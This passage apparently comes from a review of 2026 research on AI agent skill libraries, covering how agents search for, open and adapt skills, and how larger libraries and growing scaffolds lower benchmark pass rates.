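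A high score with such skills shows that the agent can follow good instructions for its current task. In deployment, the benefit also depends on whether the agent finds the skill and decides to open it. Suppose a skill adds 20 points when the agent uses it, the search finds it 65 percent of the time, and the agent opens it in 60 percent of those cases. The average gain is 20 × 0.65 × 0.60, or about 8 points, and it is smaller if failed searches lower the score.

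### From a supplied skill to a search among 34,000

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and let the agent search them by keyword and by meaning, read the results and try new queries. When the collection also included the tailored skills, the agent's top five results contained 65.5 percent of those skills on average. A single search by meaning, with the task description as the query, found 47.0 percent.

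They then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the agent has | Tasks solved (%) | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | +20.0 |
| Tailored skills, which it may load or ignore | 51.2 | +15.8 |
| Tailored skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 | +8.1 |
| Five skills from its own search, with the tailored ones in the collection | 40.1 | +4.7 |
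| Five skills from its own search, without the tailored ones in the collection | 38.4 | +3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4 | – |

The agent loses more than half of the 20-point gain before it has to search for skills. When the tailored skills were available but optional, Claude loaded all of them in only 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when distracting skills were also available.

Opening more skills doesn't necessarily help, though. When the tailored skills were optional, Kimi K2.5 opened at least one in 86 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for Claude. Making Kimi load them all barely changed its score, which was 38.5 percent instead of 38.9 percent.

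The search without tailored skills is the best test of transfer here, because nobody wrote the skills left in the collection for these tasks. Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points is smaller than its standard error, which is probably 4 or 5 points. Claude opened a skill in only 16 percent of these runs. If unopened skills have no effect, the whole gain must come from that 16 percent, and skills would have had to turn nearly one in five of those runs from failure to success.

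The other two models scored slightly lower with retrieved skills than with none. Kimi fell from 21.8 to 19.8 percent and Qwen3.5-397B from 20.5 to 19.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That may be true, but each drop amounts to fewer than two of the 84 tasks.

### Adapting the skills to the task

Liu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost benefit by having the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent attempted the task, judged its own result without access to the grader, wrote new skills from whatever was useful, and then started the task again. One task was to split a neural network across several processors. The agent found two relevant skills but opened only one, and its program failed with more than one processor. After it combined the useful parts of both skills into a new one, its program passed every test.

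The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the retrieved skills before and after this step. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks from the coding experiments, has no tailored skills.

| Tasks | Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Adapted skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, tailored skills in the collection | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
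| | Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5 | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| SkillsBench, tailored skills removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |

When the collection included the tailored skills, adaptation recovered 8.1 of the 11.1 points Claude had lost by having to search. On Terminal-Bench, all three models scored higher with adapted skills than with none, by 4.4 to 9.6 points. Claude's 7.8-point gain there is only about one and a half times its likely standard error, but a real benefit is more likely because all three models improved.

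It is less clear that the skills caused the improvement, because adaptation also gives the agent a practice attempt at the test task. An agent that made the same attempt and wrote notes without any retrieved skills might have improved as much. The practice attempt didn't help Claude on SkillsBench without tailored skills, which is some evidence against this explanation, but Terminal-Bench still needs a control without retrieved skills.

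Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptation amplifies useful content in the retrieved skills but can't make up for its absence. In support of this, a judge model rated Claude's retrieved skills as less relevant in the setting where adaptation failed. Kimi's results fit the conclusion less well. Adaptation lowered Kimi's score by 6.8 points when the tailored skills were in the collection and raised it by 3.3 when they weren't.

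They also tried improving each retrieved skill without showing the model the task. The owner of a collection could do this once in advance, rather than repeating it for each task. It raised Claude's score on Terminal-Bench by 1.9 points. On SkillsBench, one of Claude's scores rose by 1.9 points and the other fell by 1.0.

### Deciding whether to open a skill

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, agents often left relevant skills unopened. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of deciding whether to open a skill. It used 5,400 questions and programming problems, each with at least one known relevant skill, and mixed the 636 relevant skills with 25,626 others from the web. The averages below are calculated from its results for six open models.

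| Help given to the model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 44.0 |
| The top search result, placed in the prompt | 48.3 |
| A list of 50 results, from which it may open any or none | 48.3 |
| A list of 50 results, from which it must choose one | 55.2 |
| The right skill or skills | 61.4 |

The model achieved nearly two thirds of the possible gain when it had to choose a skill, but only a quarter when it could decide whether to use one. This test favours requiring a skill, however, because every task has a relevant one in the collection. In practice, an agent also gets many requests for which no skill exists, and forcing it to open one could do harm.

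Across eight models, including GPT-5.4, when the search had found a relevant skill, the model opened a skill for 36.9 percent of the tasks it had solved without one and 36.9 percent of those it had failed. Ideally, a model would open skills mainly for tasks it can't solve alone.

The strongest models did open skills more often when the search had found a relevant one. GPT-5.4 opened a skill in 36.6 percent of cases when the list included a relevant one and in 3.6 percent when it didn't. Part of this difference may come from the mix of tasks, because GPT-5.4 almost never opened a skill for logic problems, which were also among the hardest tasks to find skills for.

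### Splitting the loss from a growing library

A larger library can hurt an agent in two ways. The agent may choose badly among the skills, or the longer list of descriptions may distract it even when it chooses well. In *More Skills, Worse Agents*, an analysis from the data company Databricks, Song and Wei (2026) try to separate these effects.

One study used SkillsBench tasks where every tailored skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 percentage points on its own, which gave 38 combinations of task and model with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent first had only the helpful skills for its task, then a library that also included skills from other tasks. The pass rate fell by 8 points with 52 skills, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202. The paper reports the last drop as 21 percent, but it is in percentage points. The pass rate fell from about 47 percent to 27 percent, so the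 agents lost more than two fifths of their successes.

The table shows which skills the agents opened and how often they then solved the task.

| Skills opened | Helpful skills only: share of runs (%) | Helpful skills only: solved (%) | 202 skills: share of runs (%) | 202 skills: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0 | 52 | 52.6 | 45 |
| At least one other | 0 | – | 8.9 | 9 |
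| None | 12.0 | 12 | 38.5 | 7 |

The overall pass rate is each share multiplied by its success rate, then added up. To split the loss, Song and Wei calculate an intermediate score that combines the choices made with the small library and the success rates seen with the large one:

Small library: 0.880 × 52 + 0.120 × 12 = 47.2

Old choices, new success rates: 0.880 × 45 + 0.120 × 7 = 40.4

Large library: 0.526 × 45 + 0.089 × 9 + 0.385 × 7 = 27.2

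The agent loses 6.8 points in the first step because it carries more context, and 13.2 in the second because it makes worse choices. Song and Wei report these losses as 7 and 14 points, based on the unrounded data.

They conclude that choosing skills is the main bottleneck. The 95 percent interval for the part of the loss due to choosing skills is 6 to 26 points, so it is clearly above zero. The interval for the part due to context is −13 to +25, which is too wide to show that context matters less.

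Pooling the two models also makes context look less important than it is for either one. The separate results for the 202-skill library are:

| Model | Loss from context | Loss from choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Each cause accounts for a loss of about 10 points, averaged over the models. The pooled figure for context is lower because Haiku mostly stopped opening skills in the large library. The runs that still used only helpful skills came mainly from Sonnet, the stronger model, which raised their success rate.

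The models also made different mistakes. With 202 skills, Haiku opened none in 66 percent of runs. Sonnet nearly always opened at least one, but in 14 percent of runs the skills it opened included an unhelpful one. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, agents often opened a general frame-extraction skill that belonged to other tasks. A shorter list of candidates might help both models, but Haiku may also need an instruction to consult the library.

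The exact split is also uncertain because the shares in the table imply about 44 runs with an unhelpful skill, but Song and Wei list 109 runs in which an agent opened one first. Skills were already known to help on their tasks, so the average loss over all tasks would probably be smaller.

### EvoHarnessBench: losing tasks as the scaffold grows

People also add tools and helper agents to a scaffold over time. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these additions make agents worse at earlier tasks. It used 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one on office systems and one on varied professional work. The researchers released tools, skills or helper agents in stages, starting with those that the most tasks needed, and at each stage added tasks that required the new ones.

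In the main test, the agent starts each stage with no memory and attempts the old tasks again. The model is the same and everything the old tasks need is still available, so a lower average is probably due to either the additions or variation between runs.

| What grew | Largest relative fall in the pass rate on earlier tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Tools | 5.3 |
| Skills | 4.0 |
| Helper agents | 34.7 |

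The pass rate for helper agents was only about 4 to 5 percent, so losing a third of their successes means losing one or two tasks. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper's opening overview gives larger falls of 12.1, 13.8 and 46.4 percent.

Ke and colleagues also found that when the lead agent failed an office task it had solved before, it had usually stopped calling a helper it needed. Calls to new, irrelevant helpers were not the main problem. Haiku's tendency to leave skills unopened in a large library is a similar failure.

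The small effect of adding skills is weak evidence about large collections, because even the final libraries had only 9 to 13 skills. Agents based on GPT-5 passed 18.9 percent of the office tasks both with the full library and with only the skills each task needed. But they opened almost none of the skills, and skills that an agent doesn't open can't help or distract it much.

The pass rate rose to 24.1 percent after GEPA, the prompt-improvement method from the six-method comparison, rewrote the agent's instructions using practice tasks. When the practice tasks came with only the skills each one needed, the agent later opened 31 percent of the skills in the full library.

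### Predicting which skills will be useful

If agents choose badly from large libraries, the owner could remove weak skills in advance. *Break It Down, Pass It On* proposes a usefulness score that requires only the text of the skills and a set of task descriptions. It multiplies two quantities, both based on how similar the skill's embedding is to those of the tasks:

usefulness = specificity × abstractness

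Specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as similar to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. A skill unrelated to every task scores near 0. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread across tasks. The calculation turns the skill's similarities to the tasks into shares that add up to 1, finds how many equally relevant tasks would give the same spread, and divides that number by the total number of tasks. Usefulness is the product of the two measures, so a skill with a specificity of 0.8 and relevance spread as if evenly over 40 of 100 tasks scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

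Agents solved more tasks when they retrieved skills with higher usefulness scores. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in average usefulness score. AppWorld, for example, had both the lowest success rate and the lowest usefulness scores for retrieved skills.

A better test divided each library at its median score and ran the same agent on the same tasks with one half at a time. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over two models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. OfficeBench covers office documents, and KramaBench covers data analysis. The no-skill column is calculated from the paper's main results.

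| Benchmark | Skills taken from | No skills | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole tasks | 17.4 | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| | Subtasks | 17.4 | 29.6 | 30.5 |
| OfficeBench | Whole tasks | 37.7 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| | Subtasks | 37.7 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| KramaBench | Whole tasks | 42.3 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| | Subtasks | 42.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 |

The higher-scoring half did better in all six comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The confidence intervals overlap in five of the comparisons, and all six share models and tasks, so the advantage is probably real but small.

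An owner can't tell from the score whether to use a library at all, because even the better-ranked half of the whole-task skills did worse than using no skills on every benchmark. Calculating the score also requires descriptions of the tasks the agent will face, which here came from the benchmark itself. A company could use past requests instead, but the ranking might then be wrong for new kinds of work.

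On all three benchmarks, even the lower-scoring half of the subtask skills beat the higher-scoring half of the whole-task skills.
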